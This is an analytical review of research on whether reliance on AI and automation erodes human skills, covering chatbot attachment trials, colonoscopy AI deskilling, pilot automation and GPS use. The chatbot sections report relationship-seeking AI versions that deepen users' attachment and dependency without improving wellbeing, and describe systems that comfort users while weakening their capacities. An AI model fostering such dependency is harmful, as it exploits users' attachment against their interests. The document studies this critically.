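In the main study, a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults signed up for a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one strength, to either personal and emotional topics or UK policy debates, and to a version with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

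In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions (+0.5 and +1) scored 11 points higher for engagingness, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth session the advantage was 4 points. People had tired of the warmer versions and come to like the colder ones better. Other measures moved differently:

| Measure, 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding versions | Over the four weeks |
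|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2, not significant | No significant trend |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for starting levels |

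Participants rated their separation distress each week by how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, mostly because of a jump in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as a split between liking and wanting, a pattern known from addiction research in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

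Emotional topics had a similar effect. At first, people who discussed them found the AI more engaging than people who debated policy did, but this difference faded. Meanwhile, they increasingly wanted to bring problems to the AI between sessions and acted on what it told them. On a combined measure of the two, they scored 7 points higher than the policy group in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth.

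Engagingness, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at the moderate strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because so much warmth from a machine put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored replies from 100 existing models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28. A test that marked models down for warmth would rate the +1 version worst, even though people became more attached to the +0.5 version.

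At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Still, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). Some may have done so out of politeness, since people also say please and thank you to machines. But the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. On average, relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

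Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their separation distress rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more while their distress fell. For the remaining 23.0%, distress rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so a slight change counts as much as a steep one, and 23.0% is not an estimate of how many people became dependent. The comparison between experimental groups is more useful. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the relationship-seeking version was also used for emotional topics, as companion apps often are, there was one more for every 11 people than with a relationship-avoiding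 version used for policy debates.

The attachment brought no visible benefit to health. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed emotional topics finished with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

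People who spent the month on emotional topics had about the same emotional health as people who had a single session, while those who spent it on policy had better emotional health. Emotional conversations may therefore have done no harm in themselves but taken the place of something more beneficial. This explanation is tentative because Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the two studies, which also limits the finding that the odds of saying goodbye doubled. Comparisons between strengths or topics within the main study avoid this problem because assignment was random.

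The study measured attachment and wellbeing but did not observe participants' capacities, such as whether they could calm themselves or settle a quarrel alone. Kirk and colleagues also collected measures of competence in emotional and political matters before and after the month, but their main results do not include them. The study does show that ratings from a first session can greatly overstate how engaging people will find an assistant a month later. Early ratings are an even weaker guide to people's skills, because they don't measure skills.

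### The assistant is never taken away

The assistant is present throughout a single-session test, so the test doesn't measure what the user can do without it. In the worked example, Ruth's capacity falls steadily, but her letters stay as good as the assistant's drafts for as long as she uses them. A longitudinal study that tracked only her letters, mood and satisfaction, without a removal test, could miss the decline for the same reason. Kirk and colleagues' participants lost their AI at the end, but the researchers recorded how people felt about losing it, not how they coped with problems afterwards.

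Users also lose assistants outside of studies, when companies replace a model or close a service. In *Beyond Feeling Better*, Wang, Young and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating emotional-support systems over four timescales: a single reply, a conversation, months of use, and the end of the service. When a service ends, they would measure users' distress and whether users find support elsewhere. They also propose tracking how much of the time a person turns to the system when upset. The tests described above cover only replies and conversations.

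Wang and colleagues checked how common this gap is in research on emotional dialogue. They found 275 preprints from 2019 to 2026, kept 228 after screening, and coded a random sample of 91, stratified by year. None of the 91 measured a user's capacities or evaluated a system over time. Sixty papers built or evaluated a system, and 57 of those aimed at relief, such as comforting or reassuring the user. Two combined relief with building the user's capacities, and one was about the skills of peer counsellors. Only one of the 60 considered any risk from a list that included dependency, loss of autonomy and sycophancy.

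The coding used only titles and abstracts, so it would miss any follow-up described only in a paper's main text. The sample is also small, so up to about five of the 228 papers could have measured capacities or followed users without any of those papers being sampled. Kirk and colleagues' study shows that longitudinal research on chatbots exists, but the audit is still fairly good evidence that people who build emotional-support systems rarely report users' capacities as a main result.

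One common benchmark in this field scores a conversation by how much the user's emotional intensity falls between start and finish. Ruth's evening conversations would score very well on it. Wang and colleagues call a system a "comfort trap" if it helps in the moment while weakening the user's capacities.

### What short tests are good for

Short tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Kaffee and colleagues ran their judge model on a machine that cost an estimated $5 an hour, whereas Kirk and colleagues paid more than 3,000 people £12 an hour. Developers can run the same test on each new model before release, while they can still change it. Results from a year-long study come too late for that. GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra, for example, launched only four months apart. Simulated users also let researchers see how an assistant treats someone isolated and desperate without putting a real person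 at risk.

These tests can also detect behaviour worth preventing whether or not it causes capacity loss, such as a teenager's assistant presenting itself as better than their friends. Singh and colleagues found that models from the same company had much more similar scores than models from different companies, which suggests that training choices affect the scores and that developers could fix the problem.

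Some evidence links scores from a short test to changes in people. Kirk and colleagues scored each version of their model for relationship-seeking on single replies, and found in a trial that changing this trait changed how attached people became. A developer could therefore learn something about attachment from a test that takes minutes. Nobody has yet established a similar link between any of these scores and capacity loss.

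### What would make a score a valid predictor

Doctors use blood pressure as a sign of stroke risk because trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. To use a benchmark score the same way, researchers would need to show that assistants with worse scores cause greater losses in what people can do alone. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* says that a pass on a test of support for users' agency does not show that users become more autonomous, and calls establishing the link to real outcomes an essential next step. Validation so far has mainly checked whether the scores describe the conversations correctly. The majority view of outside experts matched the judge model in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

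The most direct study would randomly assign people to several assistants with different scores, let them use these for months, and then give everyone a removal test once the initial shock of losing the assistant had worn off. It would need several assistants because, with only two, any other difference between them, such as speed or memory, could explain the result. Kirk and colleagues' method would help because their versions started from one model and differed mainly in a single trait. The researchers would then have to test the relationship between scores and losses on assistants they had not used to work it out.

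The prediction would also have to hold after developers try to improve their scores. Suppose a company trains its assistant to end every reply by suggesting that the user talk to a friend. The assistant's score for setting boundaries would go up, but if it still wrote all of Ruth's letters, she would get no more practice than before.

The high-school mathematics experiment comes closest to the evidence needed. A judge could tell the problem-solving AI from the tutor-like one by reading a single transcript, and that difference predicted how well students later did alone. ImpactBench scores behaviours of this kind, such as guiding a student's reasoning instead of completing the task. If lost practice is the main route to harm, these scores are the most likely to predict it. But the students were still learning, so the experiment doesn't show that the same scores would predict the loss of a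 skill someone like Ruth already has.

If people lose capacities mainly through disuse, a score based on the assistant's manner might not predict that loss at all. How much Ruth forgets would depend on how many letters she hands over, and she might hand as many to a polite assistant with perfect boundaries as to a clingy one. The score would predict her loss only if the behaviour it measured changed how much she relied on the assistant. Researchers could test this by recording how often people used each assistant. If people gave the same amount of work to assistants with very different scores and lost the same amount of capacity, the scores would not predict capacity loss.

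## Skill loss among pilots and doctors who work with automation

Airline pilots and hospital doctors, like Ruth but unlike the mathematics students, had mastered their work before a machine took over part of it, so they have a skill to lose. Researchers can also score their performance, for example by checking whether an aircraft is near its assigned altitude. Several teams have measured how well pilots and doctors work without the machine, and their results conflict.

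### Pilots who let the computer navigate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, according to a government audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well 16 working airline pilots could still fly without it. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. They spent about five hours in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. A second pilot, who worked for the researchers, followed the tested pilots' orders but gave no advice.

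To test hand-flying, the researchers varied how much help the pilots had. The autopilot flew some stretches. On others, the pilots steered by hand, using either a display that showed them which way to go or the basic instruments alone. The researchers recorded an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or drifted so far off course that the needle showing the deviation reached the end of its scale.

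Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying on basic instruments alone, yet the group did it fairly well. On the way into the airport, they missed 1 of 48 course assignments, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, they missed 0, 4 and 1, and the differences were not statistically significant. They had the most trouble holding speed after breaking off a landing, when they were busy. At that point they missed 12 of 32 speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

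The pilots did worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons and paper charts, which all of them had once learned to do but none had practised recently.

| Task without the flight management computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
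| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Recognising the point at which to break off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Taking the right heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

The pilots still knew how to work the old equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. They made 2 errors in 64 attempts at tuning the beacon, flying to it and holding speed, and 20 errors in 64 attempts at the last four tasks in the table. Only one pilot made no errors.

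A single overall score would have hidden this. If we add the navigation tasks to the arrival flown on basic instruments, the pilots made 40 errors in 304 attempts, or 13%. An examiner who saw only that figure might conclude that all their skills had declined slightly and prescribe more hand-flying, which they needed least. Counting errors also hides their size. A deviation of 310 feet counted the same as each of the five altitude errors, which averaged 4,686 feet and happened because pilots read the instruction to descend, said it aloud and then did not descend.

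Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, so they would have scored almost full marks on a test of noticing, but they had more trouble acting on the problem. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check it against the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more.

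About every two minutes, except during the faults, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76), but they flew by hand as well as the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills only if they follow along while the computer navigates. But distractible pilots might make more of these errors whatever planes they had flown.

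Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, and the study had no comparison group that flew without automation. The loss is therefore an inference from the training they had all once passed. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe gives this inference some support. Pilots who stopped flying for four months could still handle the controls but remembered procedures less well, which is the same pattern the study found, even though automation was not involved.

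### Pilots who have stopped flying

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study Honeywell carried out for the FAA, looked more closely at the mental side of flying. It compared eight pilots who met the US requirement for recent flying experience with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles in seven parts and explained their decisions when the researchers paused the simulator. Eleven of the pilots who had been away flew it again five months later.

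Knowledge of how the automation works faded most. Pilots who had been away often knew what information they wanted but not which page of the flight computer held it. Those away longest were more likely to put the autopilot into the wrong mode. Pilots still remembered how a normal flight should unfold, the basic principles of the engines and controls, and the terrain around Phoenix. Of the mental skills, gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed to decline more than predicting, planning and communicating.

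The effects were mostly small. When air traffic control asked for a change during the climb, pilots who had been away took five to eight seconds longer to act. All 24 pilots landed safely. Half of them entered a holding pattern incorrectly, but the groups did not differ in this, so time away does not explain the errors. Without the group of current pilots, the researchers could easily have mistaken these errors for skill loss.

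In the second round, some pilots did not want to do the arithmetic, so they refused a request from air traffic control that they had accepted five months before. Their refusal could be a loss of willingness, but three of the five who accepted got the estimate wrong, which looks more like a loss of capacity. Recall improved during the simulated trip, so part of the early trouble was a lack of warm-up, as with the surgical students. One pilot who had been away for more than a year recognised having "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

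These findings rest on eight people per group and largely on the researchers' coding of what pilots said. They also concern stopping work altogether. A pilot on leave loses practice with the autopilot along with everything else, which is probably why knowledge of the autopilot declined first. Ruth is in nearly the opposite position because she practises with her assistant every day.

### Fewer growths found after AI arrived

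In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

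*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that acquired an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. For a separate trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months before it arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in medicine for 28 years on average.

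Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and warning symptoms, the odds of finding one were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

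Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. If they are right, the doctors may have kept the ability to spot adenomas but stopped searching as hard. Because the doctors were still using AI on other days, the study cannot show whether the change would have lasted after they stopped using it altogether.

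### What else changed in Poland

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national bowel cancer screening programme, which gave the four centres room for patients from their waiting lists. The number of eligible examinations, counting those done with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time.

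The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Their median age was 59, down from 62, and adenomas are much more common after 60. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by grouping patients as under or over 60. They also note that the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate. But they did not know why 37% of the patients were examined, so they could not fully adjust for a change in who was referred.

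Doctors may also have withdrawn the camera faster and missed more because their clinics were busier, regardless of whether AI was available. The researchers had no record of how long each withdrawal took.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same doctors had earlier managed without it, although trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Patients with fewer adenomas would explain low rates both with and without AI, as would doctors who had become less attentive in both conditions. A loss of unaided skill alone would not explain the low rate with AI, unless this AI was much less helpful than those in the trials.

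The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's change could easily be chance. Rates fell furthest at centres that had started high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where unusually good results drift back towards the average by themselves. The number of advanced (more dangerous) adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any growths the doctors were missing were mostly the less dangerous ones.

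The fall of 6 percentage points is therefore a poor estimate of how fast doctors forget, although Park and colleagues used it as one in their model. The AI may still have done harm.

In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may have shifted their skill to other tasks rather than lost it. When a tool reliably points out growths, doctors can put less effort into scanning and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they have found. That would be reasonable while the AI works, but unsafe if nobody kept up the old skill for when it fails. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that the damage could be worse than reported, because the study had left out sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that detection of these lesions might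 indeed suffer more, because finding them takes more mental effort, and described their study as meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

### A Japanese study with no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the centre's examination rooms had AI, and the same doctors worked in rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, from a pool of 5,717 eligible patients. They grouped the doctors by whether each had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the centre introduced AI, and left out novices.

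The study tracked performance over time using cumulative summation, a running total that moves in one direction when a doctor does better than a set target and in the other when the doctor does worse. A change in its slope shows that the doctor is improving or getting worse. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, while those who started with low rates stayed about the same.

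An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this as reassuring but noted that the study covered only one centre and that some of its authors had developed the AI system. The editorial also wrongly described the Polish result as a drop especially among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in that study were veterans.

Doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Those with low detection rates did not improve or decline, but they might have improved if they had worked without AI throughout, and this centre had no doctors working without AI for comparison.

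Henry and East (2026) raised a different objection in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. In Okumura and colleagues' own data, doctors working without AI had found more large adenomas than doctors working with it, and had found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. Henry and East suggested that the AI draws doctors' attention away from serious growths and towards trivial ones. If so, a good overall detection rate could hide a harmful change in what doctors look for.

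Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that growths averaging one or two centimetres across are hard to miss with or without AI. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching had missed. The reply gives high-grade adenomas as 3.0% with AI and 4.6% without, but the counts behind these figures are 72 and 79, in groups of equal size. The percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, so the many small growths found with AI lower the share that are serious. Counted per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears, but the difference in cancers remains, at 16 against 31.

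This dispute is about how doctors perform with the AI on, so it has little bearing on whether they become less skilled at working without it. But it shows that the adenoma detection rate has the same weakness as an overall score for pilots, because a doctor who finds a two-millimetre growth gets as much credit as one who finds a tumour.

### Taking the AI away in Norway

The Polish and Japanese doctors were all still using AI when the researchers measured their unaided work. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study in which doctors stopped using AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Before the study, seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies and six had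 done more. Yuichi Mori co-authored both this study and the Polish one.

The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, it barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

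Much of the apparent gain to 36.3% comes from a change in which doctors did the examinations. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so colleagues with higher rates counted for more. After adjustment for which doctor did each examination, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03, or practically no change. For the experienced doctors it was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a lasting fall as large as the one in Poland, at least for polyps of this size.

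Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been real but temporary, occurring while doctors switch between working with and without AI and disappearing after the AI is gone. That would fit a shift in attention or effort better than a loss of ability. But their Norwegian study could also have missed a loss of skill, because it did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small adenomas. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also had about 17 months between the first and last phases in which to improve, so unchanged performance could mean that they learned less than they would have without AI.

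| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | High and low detectors, no novices | 7 less experienced, 6 experienced |
| Unaided work measured | On AI-free days, in the first months of AI use | In AI-free rooms, over three years | After the AI was gone |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma or cancer | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
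| Compared with | The same doctors before AI | The same doctors over time | The same doctors before AI |
| Doctors who never had AI | None | None | None |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | Did not change significantly |

### What would decide between them

The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never had the AI. If detection had also fallen in early 2022 at Polish centres without AI, the suspended screening programme would be the likely cause. Steady detection at those centres would greatly strengthen the evidence that the AI caused the decline.

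Such a comparison is feasible on a large scale. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) studied US veterans' hospitals in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. Its main finding was that having the devices raised detection. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that 42 randomly chosen facilities received AI and 97 did not, and that the data cover more than 334,000 colonoscopies. To measure deskilling with the same design, researchers would also need data from days when the 42 facilities worked without AI and from a period after its removal.

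The three explanations then predict different results. If patients or workload caused the fall in detection in Poland, detection without AI should fall about equally in both groups of facilities. If AI makes doctors less attentive for as long as they use it, detection without AI should fall only in the facilities that have it, and recover soon after they stop using it. If doctors have lost capacity, the fall should last much longer. The researchers would need to count small and large growths separately and time each withdrawal of the colonoscope, because a doctor who finds fewer growths after a quicker look may not have lost any ability.

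### Lessons for research on assistants

The pilots' results suggest that researchers should score the parts of a skill separately. For Ruth, choosing tactful words may be as automatic as holding an altitude, while noticing that her sister has gone quiet, or remembering what they last fell out about, needs continuous attention. Nobody has tested whether personal skills divide the way flying skills do. If they do, the parts that need continuous attention should fade first, and a general rating of how well Ruth handled the conversation could miss the loss.

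It also helps if people sometimes work without AI in ordinary life. Nobody could have seen a change in Poland if the AI had been on every day. The date determined whether the AI was available, so doctors could not save it for their most difficult patients. If Ruth chose which quarrels to handle alone, she would probably choose the easy ones, and her results would make her look more skilled than she is.

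Regular unaided work may protect a skill as well as test it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of doctors' work with and without it. But practice has to resemble the real difficulty. In the simulator, pilots who said they rehearsed puzzling instrument readings at their airlines handled the faults no better than pilots who did not, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

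Comparison with unexposed people matters most when a skill is changing anyway. Doctors improve with experience, and the difficulty of their work varies with their patients. Ruth's quarrels with her sister would vary even more. Ruth could look worse at dealing with her in a year when the sister loses her job, and better in a year when the sister moves abroad.

### Where the comparison weakens

A pilot who is at 7,000 feet but should be at 3,000 has clearly made a mistake, and a pathologist can examine a growth under a microscope and say what it was. Ruth's reply to her sister can't be checked in the same way. A reply that ends the quarrel within the hour may concede something she will resent for years, and one that prolongs it may have been necessary. Ruth, her sister and an impartial listener could judge the same conversation differently without any of them being wrong.

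The other person also reacts, unlike an adenoma. If Ruth becomes less patient, her sister may start to avoid difficult subjects, and their conversations will go more smoothly while Ruth's skill declines. Her sister might equally be the one who becomes less patient, and Ruth would then seem to have got worse when only her task had got harder.

Pilots and doctors also start from a known level of skill. All 16 pilots had trained in beacon navigation, so Casner and colleagues could reasonably treat their errors as signs of decline. Ruth never had to pass a test in handling her family. If she deals badly with her sister in December, and nobody measured how she did in January before she had the assistant, she may have been no better then.

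## Navigation aids and spatial memory

Drivers who use GPS are more like Ruth than pilots are. They chose the tool themselves, they use it in ordinary life, and nobody tested how well they could find their way without it. They have also relied on it for much longer than anyone has relied on a chatbot. Even so, the most direct evidence of a decline in people's own ability to navigate comes from a study that retested only 13 people.

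### Mental maps and learned turns

Ruth could find her way to her sister's house in two ways. She might know where the station, the river and the church lie in relation to each other, which psychologists call a cognitive map. Or she might have learned a sequence of turns, such as left at the church and right at the second set of lights. Following the sequence takes less thought, but it doesn't help if roadworks block the turn at the church. A cognitive map would let her work out a detour.

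Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, explain that navigating by mental map depends on the hippocampus, which also supports memory for events, while following learned turns depends on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits. Damage to one system can leave the other working. Obeying spoken directions resembles following a learned sequence of turns, so they expected heavy GPS users to rely less on mental maps even when navigating without GPS.

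A driver could reach the right house using either method. To tell the two methods apart, Dahmani and Bohbot used two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees.

In the first maze, 12 paths lead out from a central platform, presented as six pairs of neighbours. One path in each pair hides an object. A participant might learn that the object lies slightly to the right of the pyramids, or might learn to go left on seeing the pyramids. Both methods work until the researchers pair the paths differently without moving the objects, so that a path that was on the left of its pair is now on the right. Someone with a mental map still finds the objects, while someone who learned to go left takes the wrong path. Participants make four of these choices in each of two test trials, and the second trial also shows whether they learn from mistakes in the first.

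In the second maze, participants collect objects from four of eight paths and then find the other four. Once they have mastered this, a wall goes up and hides the landmarks. People who relied on a mental map should make more mistakes than people who memorised a sequence. Participants also draw the maze and explain how they solved it, and the researchers count the landmarks each participant noticed and used.

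### Fifty drivers, and thirteen of them three years later

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. Interviewers estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use by asking about their weekly use and how it had changed over the years. One questionnaire asked how often they relied on GPS in various situations, and another asked how dependent on it they felt, for example whether they were anxious driving without it. About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back for a follow-up they had not originally planned. Many participants had moved away, and 13 returned.

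The table shows how GPS hours correlated with maze results. A negative number means people with more GPS hours scored lower, and an asterisk marks a result that is significant by the paper's criterion. The right-hand column shows how the change in each score related to GPS hours since the first visit, adjusted for the first score and earlier GPS experience.

| | Lifetime GPS hours, 50 drivers | GPS hours since first visit, 13 drivers |
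|---|---|---|
| First maze, first test trial | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| First maze, second test trial | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| First maze, both trials | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Drawing of the second maze | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Use of a mental map in the second maze | −0.20* | −0.27 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

The links among the 50 drivers are weak, but several of the follow-up figures look much stronger. Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS use probably caused a decline, although they caution that some of the correlations could be spurious.

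The two columns show different results for the first maze. Among the 50 drivers, more GPS experience was linked to lower scores on the first test trial but not the second, while in the follow-up the link appeared on the second trial but not the first. The figure of −0.68 is for the second trial alone, where each person's score comes from only four choices between two paths. The follow-up found no significant link with the combined score from both trials, which the paper treats as its measure of whether someone used a mental map.

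These correlations also don't show that heavy users got worse. The same pattern would appear if everyone improved from having done the mazes before, but light users improved more.

Even a real decline in the scores could reflect a change of habit, since a driver may still be able to build a mental map but no longer bother. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to check this among the 17 drivers who had used a mental map in the second maze. Those with more GPS experience noticed fewer landmarks (−0.37), but none of the other four measures showed a significant link to GPS experience. This only weakly supports the paper's claim that GPS affects how well people use mental maps as well as how often.

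### How little 13 people can establish

A correlation based on a few people is imprecise, and a confidence interval shows how imprecise. The usual method converts the correlation *r* into a quantity *z* whose error is easy to calculate from the number of people, *n*:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3)

For a correlation of −0.68 among 13 people, *z* is −0.83 and its standard error is 0.32. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.90 to −0.21. Allowing for the two adjustments widens it to between −0.91 and −0.14. Dahmani and Bohbot got −0.91 to −0.10 by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data. They describe their intervals as one-tailed, so an ordinary two-sided interval might be wider.

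Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for. The paper's interval implies that GPS use could account for anywhere from almost none (1%) to most (83%) of the differences in how people's scores changed. With about 115 people, the same correlation would have an interval from −0.77 to −0.57.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 13 people and adjustment for two variables, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.60 to be significant by a conventional test. If the true correlation were −0.20, as found among the 50 drivers, it would reach significance only if chance roughly tripled it. The paper reports 7 of its 22 follow-up correlations as significant, and four of those would pass the conventional test. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 independent tests. But these tests all use the same 13 people, so a few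 unusual drivers could have produced several of the results.

### Did poor navigators turn to GPS?

People who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS, which could produce such correlations even if GPS did no harm. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation using a questionnaire on sense of direction. They reason that if poor navigators had turned to GPS, people with more GPS hours should have rated their sense of direction lower. The correlation between GPS hours and self-rated sense of direction was 0.07 and not significant.

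This argument works only if the questionnaire identifies people with poor spatial memory, and in this study it did not. Ratings were not significantly linked to any result in the second maze. In the first maze, people who rated their sense of direction higher did worse on the second test trial (−0.28), the same trial that later gave the −0.68. A driver with weak spatial memory could have used GPS heavily for that reason and still thought her sense of direction was fine.

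Drivers who felt dependent on GPS did rate their sense of direction lower (−0.58). Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, found nearly the same correlation, −0.56, between sense of direction and a felt need for GPS among 249 people, most of them students. People who used turn-by-turn directions more also rated themselves lower (−0.46), but checking traffic and arrival times, the most common use, was not significantly linked to sense of direction. Lifetime hours combine all these uses. A poor navigator who needs the directions and a good one who is avoiding traffic may have the same total, which could explain why Dahmani and Bohbot found no link with hours.

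Topete and colleagues leave the direction of causation open and suggest that it could run both ways. People who doubt their sense of direction may use GPS more, get less practice navigating, and become worse at it, which gives them more reason to doubt themselves.

The follow-up provides almost no data to support the argument. The correlation between GPS hours and change in self-rated sense of direction was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which excludes almost no possible value. Dahmani and Bohbot nevertheless infer from this correlation that GPS use explains any decline in spatial memory.

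### The test can decide the answer

A 2024 meta-analysis of this research by Laura Miola and colleagues reviewed 23 studies out of 907 articles and pooled the results of 18, according to the University of Padua's *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*. *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that heavier GPS use had very weak links with worse knowledge of the environment and a worse sense of direction. It had no significant link with wayfinding, which is getting from one place to another. The analysis of each outcome used 11 studies.

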